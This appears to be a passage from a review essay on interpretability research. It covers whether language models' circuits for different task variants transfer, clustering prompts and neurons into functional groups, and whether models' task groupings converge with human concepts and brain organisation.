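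The researchers used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They repeated the search three times per condition with new words, which produced 75 circuits.

In Pythia-1.4B, the edges of circuits from different word-frequency bands had a Jaccard index of 0.37, barely below the 0.39 for repeated searches on the same band. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently. Across the five models, about nine in ten of the edges that seemed specific to one band appeared in only one of the three searches.

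To find out what those edges do, Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the ones specific to one band, and calculated

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on other bands / gain in accuracy on the edges' own band

In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others, so their efficiency, the ratio of the second gain to the first, was 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by one point. The lowest efficiency was 81%, in the smallest model, which performs poorly on the task anyway. In the other four models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that was missing with the common edges alone.

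In another test, which did not use the circuits, the researchers took the model's activation at the last position of one prompt and put it into another prompt with words from a different band. In the four larger models, the answer followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, almost the same rate as when both prompts came from the same band.

To check that the method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task where the first token tells the model either to copy from the prompt or to recall an answer from a memorised table. In the six models that demonstrably used different parts for the two rules, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other (an efficiency of −6%). The method can therefore detect a sharp division, although mechanisms in ordinary language models may differ less cleanly.

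However, the circuits for different bands weren't fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits from the more common bands were only 72% accurate on rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. When they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement, band-specific edges again transferred well, with efficiencies of 94% to 99%. But circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

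This is a reason to be careful with the 86 one-way pairs. Rai and colleagues gave all their circuits the same number of edges, so size can't explain the asymmetries. But circuits of equal size can contain different spare edges, and some of those edges may happen to suit a second variant. Repeating each search, as Makou and colleagues did, would show how often that happens.

Otherwise the two studies conflict less than they seem to. There is no obvious reason why making words rarer would change how a model copies them, but moving the answer to the end of a list might. The difference between 0.93 and 0.27 is also far larger than any difference Makou and colleagues found between repeated searches, where a circuit from one search kept 99–102% of its accuracy on the prompts from another. The failures of about six points are much less certain.

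Makou and colleagues also worked with edges between whole components, and they say that their results don't rule out specialisation among smaller units.

### Sorting prompts before looking for a circuit

If a set of prompts may contain several mechanisms, one remedy is to sort the prompts first and find a circuit for each group. Rai and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately, without averaging.
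2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. The prompt becomes a list of ones and zeros, with up to about a million entries in the larger models.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers that preserve as much of the variation between prompts as possible.
4. Use a standard clustering algorithm, k-means, to group prompts with similar numbers.
5. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

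The first experiments clustered prompts from mixtures of different tasks, without task labels. Every cluster contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, a mixture of names and repeated sequences produced four clusters for names and three for sequences. The name clusters partly matched the task's variants, with one mostly for prompts with three people, one for two people, and two for "Person X" and "Person Y". The sequence clusters mixed patterns of different lengths, which fits the finding that circuits for those variants transfer in both directions.

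Separating names from repeated sequences is an easy test because the prompts look so different that clustering them by their words would probably work too. Variants of one task are harder to separate, and the method did well only in the clearest cases. For the seven pairs whose circuits failed in both directions, 87% to 100% of the prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. In four of those seven pairs, circuits from different clusters clearly worked on different variants. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups at separating what the circuits could do.

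The researchers also set the number of clusters to the number of variants in these tests, because the automatic choice split the prompts too finely. The clusters therefore recover some differences that the researchers had built into the prompts. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms to test with the circuits.

### Groups found without task labels

A more ambitious approach starts with ordinary text instead of tasks. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried an early version in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They conjectured that a language model's abilities consist of many separate units of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that larger models perform better because they learn more of them. To look for quanta, they grouped the individual tokens that a model predicts.

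Their method relies on gradients, here the direction in which each of the model's parameters would have to change to improve one prediction. If two predictions depend on the same part of the model, their gradients should be large for the same parameters and point in similar directions. Michaud and colleagues scale every gradient g to length 1 and define the similarity of predictions i and j as

Cᵢⱼ = 1 − arccos(gᵢ · gⱼ) / π

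The similarity between two predictions is 1 if their gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite. A clustering algorithm then groups the predictions by these similarities.

The calculation takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used the smallest Pythia model and 10,000 tokens that it predicted correctly and with confidence. They divided these into 400 clusters of about 25 tokens each. One cluster contains number sequences for the model to continue. Its examples share the next step, although their correct tokens differ. In most clusters, the model predicts the same token in each example, but the researchers say it usually does so for the same reason as well.

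The method puts each token in one cluster, as if the model needed only one skill to predict it. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic". When they compared models of different sizes, predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes, which would suggest that several skills contribute. The "bag of heuristics" also suggests this, because one subtraction depends on many rules.

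Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, group neurons and texts at the same time. They ran a balanced selection of instructions and answers through three Qwen2.5 models and recorded each neuron's average activity on each text. They then divided both the neurons and the texts into K modules, each with a set of neurons U and a set of texts S. The algorithm moves one neuron at a time to the module that most improves a score, does the same for the texts, and repeats until nothing moves. The score is ξ × B, where ξ is the average activity of neurons on texts in their own module and

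B = K / Σₖ (1 / |Uₖ||Sₖ|)

The second factor, B, is larger when the modules are similar in size. With 100 neurons and 100 texts, two equal modules give B = 2,500. If one module has 99 of each and the other has one of each, B is only about 2.

With ten modules in the 3-billion-parameter model, one was for algorithmic programming and another for writing. With 20, programming split into several modules, including one for debugging, and writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. These names are much closer to everyday categories than the names usually given to circuits.

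The method may be part of the reason, because it rewards modules of equal size and starts from a balanced selection of texts, which favours broad topics over rare skills. It also averages activity over the whole text, so a module for mathematics could be responding to mathematical vocabulary rather than calculating. Yu and colleagues divided the largest model into 15 modules, and a simple classifier predicted a text's category label from their activity with 82% accuracy. Modules from ordinary k-means clustering gave 79%, so the topics seem easy to detect from neuron activity under almost any grouping. A better test of the mathematics module's function would be to disable it and check whether the model can still do sums.

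The modules also cannot show how much two abilities overlap, because the algorithm assigns each neuron to exactly one module. A neuron that matters for both mathematics and writing has to go to one of them. The modules are therefore "decoupled" as much because of this rule as because of how the model works.

### How many groups people could name

Groups found without task labels still need names before anyone can compare them with human categories. In all three studies, the researchers supplied either the names or the labels the names were based on.

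| Study | Number of groups | How many had a recognisable meaning | Source of the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | 400, chosen by the researchers | "Many, though not all", with no count | The researchers' own reading of the examples |
| Yu and colleagues | 10, 15 or 20, chosen by the researchers | All | The researchers, using language models' summaries of texts that strongly activated each module |
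| Rai and colleagues, names and sequences in GPT-2 small | 7, chosen automatically | All 7 matched a task, and the 4 for names partly matched variants | Labels the researchers gave the prompts when they wrote them |

The proportion of groups that received a name depends heavily on how fine the groups are. Almost any collection of texts about computers can be called "programming", so it isn't surprising that all of the 10 or 20 broad modules received a name. A name for one of 400 small clusters has to explain why a model predicts particular tokens, and some of those clusters did not receive one.

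Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their arithmetic rules, which they defined after looking for patterns that people could recognise. They could not clearly identify a pattern in the 9% of neurons that fit none of the rules. They suggest that a better method would find the rules without human bias, though people would still have to name them.

A fairer test would use people who had no part in the research. One group could see half of a cluster's examples and write a name for the cluster. A second group could then use only that name to pick the other half out of a mixture of examples. If the second group did much better than chance, the name would capture something about the cluster. The same test on random clusters would show how readily people invent names for examples that have nothing in common.

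## Why a model's groupings might match human ones, or fail to

A model's groups of tasks could match the ones people use for at least two reasons. Han and colleagues think that brains and language models arrived at a similar division of labour separately, much as bats and birds each evolved wings, because both have to solve many kinds of problem. Models might also learn the division from text that people wrote. But the groups might not match, because a step such as copying or comparing is useful in almost any kind of task.

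### The argument from interference

The argument for separate arrival has four premises:

1. Predicting text can require several kinds of reasoning at once. Near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to narrow down the suspects, guess at their motives and work out whether a bullet could have come through the window.
2. Different computations interfere with each other if they use the same neurons. Their signals can collide during processing, and an update that improves one computation during training can damage another.
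3. Giving each kind of computation its own neurons reduces both problems.
4. Training finds this arrangement, as evolution did.

Han and colleagues add that models help to rule out another explanation for specialisation, that it arises from the need to save energy. The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and it could save some by using only a small fraction of its neurons for each task. Nothing in a language model's training penalises the number of active neurons, so if models specialise anyway, the need to save energy can't be essential for specialisation.

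The first premise is plausible, but the 46 tasks don't test it. Each prompt is short and targets one domain, so the study doesn't include the situation that is supposed to cause the separation.

The second premise depends on how often two computations occur together. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, signals that were rarely active together could share neurons with little interference. A model has to process language in nearly every text, but it seldom has to trace a loop in a program and judge someone's embarrassment in the same sentence. Interference should therefore push language and reasoning onto separate neurons more strongly than it separates one kind of reasoning from another. The 46-task results fit this, though the formats and answers of the language tasks could produce the same pattern.

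When a network learns one task and then another, the second can damage what it learned from the first, which is a well-known problem. Developers usually train language models on a mixture of texts, so each update balances many kinds of problem. This probably reduces the pressure to handle them with separate circuits.

Signals can also share neurons without interfering if they lie along separate directions, as Saha and colleagues' results suggest. The third premise therefore explains why signals should be separable, but not why individual neurons should specialise.

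Even if all four premises hold, they don't determine where the boundaries should fall. The prompts "7 + 5 =" and "7 − 5 =" are nearly identical but have different answers, so a model that mixed them up would often be wrong. It is much less likely to confuse a sum with a story about jealousy. Interference alone might therefore separate addition from subtraction before it separated arithmetic from social reasoning. To get the human categories, we also have to assume that tasks in the same domain share useful steps and that tasks in different domains mostly don't. This is easy to believe for mathematics and code, but less obvious for buoyancy and elasticity.

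### Specialisation in smaller networks

Some evidence for the fourth premise comes from networks trained without any text. Han and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Yang and colleagues, who trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to monkeys. A recurrent network processes its input step by step and carries its activity forward from each step to the next. The 256 units in one network formed about a dozen clusters, each active in a particular set of tasks. Disabling a cluster mainly hurt performance on the tasks in its set.

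Many of the clusters served several tasks, although Han and colleagues describe them as groups of neurons that each serve a single task. One cluster was active when the network had to compare two stimuli, with or without a delay. The clusters matched steps that tasks share more than they matched whole tasks.

Yang and colleagues then trained 256 versions of the network with different settings. The number of clusters depended most on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its activity. Among networks that learned all 20 tasks, more than 80% of those with functions that can rise without limit formed more than five clusters. About 80% of those with functions that level off formed only two, the fewest the analysis allowed. All the networks were trained on the same tasks, so varied tasks are not enough to make units specialise. A penalty on the units' activity, a rough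 counterpart of a limit on energy use, made less difference, which supports Han and colleagues on energy. Language models mostly use functions without an upper limit, so they may also tend to form clusters.

The order of training also affected the clusters, which appeared when the tasks were mixed together. When the networks learned the tasks one after another, with a technique that protected what they had already learned, individual units took part in a wider mix of tasks and looked more like neurons recorded in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. If damage during learning were the main reason for specialisation, we would expect learning the tasks one after another to produce more of it, although the protective technique may have changed the result.

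*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) found that vision networks trained to recognise both faces and objects developed a separate system for each. Other visual categories separated to varying degrees. Nobody built in the division between faces and objects, so it is a good parallel to the human brain, which has an area that responds selectively to faces.

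In both experiments, though, the researchers supplied the categories. Each recurrent network received a signal identifying its current task, and the vision networks learned from two kinds of labelled image. A language model has a single objective, predicting the next token, and no signal marks which text involves arithmetic and which involves social reasoning. The experiments show that training can produce specialised parts, but they can't show how a model would group tasks without labels.

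Networks also do not always follow the labels they are given. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks trained on five tasks that most people would put in one category, because all five involve choosing between options. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping directions in the networks' activity. The fifth used directions almost at right angles to the rest, because it presented the options one after another and the network had to remember the first.

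### Categories inherited from text

The comparison with wings works because birds and bats evolved them independently. Language models, by contrast, learn from text written by people whose brains may already divide labour in this way. That text is also partly sorted, with sums in textbooks and accounts, programs in code repositories, and feelings in novels and messages. A model might form groups that match human ones just because each kind of text has its own vocabulary and setting, even if the computations never interfered with each other.

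*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much human category structure a model can learn from text. The researchers used 1,049 items, such as "robin" and "chair", that people had rated as members of 34 categories in 1970s psychology studies. For each of more than 40 models, they clustered the items' vectors into as many groups as there were human categories, then compared those groups with the human ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models' input vectors scored about 0.45 on average and their best layers about 0.55.

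Model size mattered little. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word a fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it, came close to the best scores of modern models. These methods can't do arithmetic or follow a story, so no conflict between kinds of reasoning could have shaped their vectors. Knowing which words appear near each other seems to be enough to recover much of the division between categories such as birds and furniture.

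The match was much weaker within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and Shani and colleagues checked whether the vector for "robin" was also closer to the one for "bird". For most models that generate text, closeness between input vectors had a rank correlation below 0.15 with human typicality ratings, compared with 0.38 for BERT. A model can therefore sort words into roughly the same categories as people without organising the members of each category as people do.

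They also argue that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, at the expense of nuance. Their measure adds the information that a grouping carries about its items to the spread of the items within each group:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group)

where X is the set of items, C is the grouping and β sets the weight of the second term. The models' groups had lower values of L than the human categories for every number of groups tested. But this comparison favours the models, because the distances are between vectors in a model and the clustering algorithm works by making those distances small. Human categories had no chance to adapt to the same vectors.

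The study covers categories of things rather than tasks, so it shows only that models could inherit human task categories from text. GPT-2 small also learned from human text but shows only weak grouping, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But a small model may learn less about how human text is organised, so inheritance could still explain the groups in larger models.

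An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing how the text is organised while keeping the problems the same. Researchers could generate artificial text with four kinds of problem, two that need one type of computation and two that need another. In the first version, problems that need the same computation would share vocabulary and documents. In the second, each problem would share vocabulary and documents with one that needs the other computation. Researchers would train a model on each version, then use neutrally worded prompts to find its circuits. If the circuits grouped by computation both times, the models would not have needed to inherit the groups. If the groups changed with the documents, inheritance would be the better explanation. A third version could require both computations in a single answer, which should increase the separation if interference causes it.

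### Steps that serve many tasks

Deciding which of two numbers is larger, which stone is heavier or which sister is older requires a comparison. A model that learned to compare separately in each domain would use more neurons and have fewer examples to learn from each time. If it learned one comparison step, it could use that step in all three domains, and also on quantities it had never compared before. GPT-2 Medium does share a step between tasks, using one copying mechanism for both names and colours.

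Brains also seem to reuse the same components for different purposes. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* examines mice that had to remember a stimulus, match it to a second one and then wait before responding. The same set of directions in medial prefrontal cortex activity held the stimulus during the first delay and the coming response during the second. The storage step did not depend on what the mouse was storing, and mice did better when the two delays shared more of these directions. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2022), in *Multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, similarly report that recurrent networks trained on many tasks reuse patterns of activity across them.

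Reuse and specialisation are compatible, since a part can specialise in a step that many tasks need. The disagreement is about whether tasks share parts when they need the same step or when they concern the same subject. Suppose researchers found circuits for four tasks: judging which stone is heavier, whether a stone floats, which friend is angrier, and whether a friend is lying. If sharing follows the subject, the two stone tasks should overlap most with each other, as should the two friend tasks. If it follows the step, the largest overlap should be between "heavier" and "angrier", which both require a comparison. Most of the 46 tasks don't vary step and subject separately like this, so high overlap within a domain could come from a shared step or a shared subject.

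### Natural abstractions

Under two broader hypotheses, different minds and models should end up with the same concepts. One is AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which *Natural Abstractions* summarises as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions.

Most details of an object make no difference far away from it. Predicting how a gear will affect the rest of a machine requires knowing its angle, not the position of every atom. Such summaries are useful to any system that predicts the world. If people use the same ones, models should arrive at human concepts even without being taught them. *Natural Abstractions* formally proves several of Wentworth's theoretical results but criticises the programme's progress and research methods.

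The hypothesis is about concepts such as mass, whereas task categories are groups of activities. It gives us reason to expect a model to represent an object's mass, and perhaps to use the same representation wherever mass matters, whether in a physics question or a story about moving a piano. The model would then share a representation across task categories, so convergence on human concepts could make its circuits match human task categories less well.

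Some concepts may be less natural than others. The concept of a tree depends mostly on what trees are like, but concepts such as fairness and embarrassment may depend on human instincts and history. If so, a model that developed without human text would be more likely to share people's physical concepts than their social ones.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks trained on different data, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Two networks agree, in their sense, if they treat the same things as similar. If a language model's vectors for "apple" and "orange" are close together, an image model's vectors for pictures of the two fruits should be close as well. One reason to expect this is that fewer representations can support many tasks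 than can support a few, so general-purpose models have fewer ways to differ. In an idealised world, Huh and colleagues show that certain learners end up with

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that events a and b occur together. Things that occur together more often than chance would predict get similar vectors.

But two models can represent the same similarities between tasks and still differ in which neurons those tasks share. Suppose one model represents a grammar prompt as (1, 0) and an arithmetic prompt as (0, 1), so each prompt has its own neuron. Another model represents them as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The distance between the prompts is about 1.41 in both models, so they match completely by this standard, but in the second model both neurons respond to both prompts. The Platonic hypothesis could therefore be true even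 if no two models divided tasks among their neurons in the same way.

The evidence for the hypothesis has also become less clear. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can look more alike by chance. Wider layers raise the similarity score even between unrelated vectors. Deeper models offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. To correct for both, they shuffled the data so that images no longer went with their captions and recorded the scores that resulted. The corrected score is

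s′ = max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

where s is the original score and τ is a threshold that about 95% of the shuffled scores don't exceed. An original score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned images. A measure that compares all the similarities at once had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction, and 0.45 after it. A measure of whether two models agree on each item's ten nearest neighbours still had a correlation of about 0.85 after the correction. The researchers conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart things are.

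Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to the best pair of layers can cause the drop, so convergence on the larger scale remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that survived the correction differ from those that did not in what they compare as well as in scale.

None of these measures captures how a model uses its representations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious and that a stronger hypothesis would need an analysis of what representations do in tasks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) comes closer to such an analysis, reporting that models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters agree mostly in the layers that process the input, and agree most on hard problems, where their reasoning fails.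 On this view, models take in a problem similarly before working on it in different ways.

The same study found that models with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), and it infers that training makes models less alike. But random networks may score high because they mostly preserve which prompts contain the same words, and word overlap is a poor guide to shared meaning. Either way, a high similarity score is poor evidence that models share an understanding.

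### One task in different model families

If similar demands lead to similar solutions, different models should have similar circuits for a simple task. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tests this with number comparison in models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen models had very similar circuits regardless of size, with a few attention heads writing the signal that mattered. In other model families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components.

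The similarity within Qwen is weak evidence of convergence, because models in one family usually have similar training data and designs. The differences between families are more informative, because comparing two numbers is about as simple and well defined as a task can be. If models don't converge on a mechanism for this task, there is little reason to expect them to converge on one for moral judgement.

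This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 46-task comparison, where the pairs of tasks that overlap most were largely the same across models. Models may group tasks similarly even where their mechanisms differ. For example, one model might compare numbers with a few heads and another with many scattered components, but in each model the circuit for comparing prices could resemble the circuit for comparing years.

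### Do mental categories fit the brain?

The convergence argument also depends on human brains being divided according to the four domains. Neuroscientists disagree about how far any mental categories correspond to brain regions.

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argues that the brain routinely puts existing circuits to new uses, which he calls neural reuse. On this view, a region takes part in many kinds of task, and tasks differ in which regions work together. The psychologist Russell Poldrack questions the list of mental functions itself, which researchers call a cognitive ontology. Terms such as "working memory" come from psychology, and a brain region's function may not match any of them, so the list may need to change to fit what the brain does.

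Brain recordings offer some support to both sides. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reports that an artificial network fitted to activity in the brain's face area was better at telling faces apart than networks fitted to other visual areas, as we would expect if the area specialises in faces. But *Quantitative models reveal the organization of diverse cognitive functions in the brain* compared brain activity in six people across more than 100 tasks and found groups quite unlike the four domains. The largest groups contained visual, auditory and movement tasks, and others involved language, memory and introspection. The researchers settled on six groups by eye, and some of the grouping may also reflect how they presented each task, just as prompt format can affect circuits in a model.

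The comparison also depends on the scale of measurement. Each point in a brain scan averages over very many neurons, so a region that serves many tasks could still contain separate neurons for each. Similarly, an MLP block in a language model can serve many tasks while its individual neurons are specialised. Anderson's claim about regions is therefore compatible with specialised neurons, and a model's specialised neurons are not directly comparable to specialised brain regions.

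If reuse is as common as Anderson thinks, a model with cleanly separated domains would resemble the brain less than one whose domains share a lot. If Poldrack's worry is justified, a model's agreement with the four domains might mean only that the labels capture a broad difference between the tasks, such as subject matter, that affects both brains and models.

Researchers could avoid relying on the labels by scanning people while they do the same 46 tasks. For each pair of tasks, they could then compare the similarity in brain activity with the overlap between the model's circuits. If the same tasks grouped together in both, including where both groupings differed from the four domains, the case for a common organisation would be much stronger.
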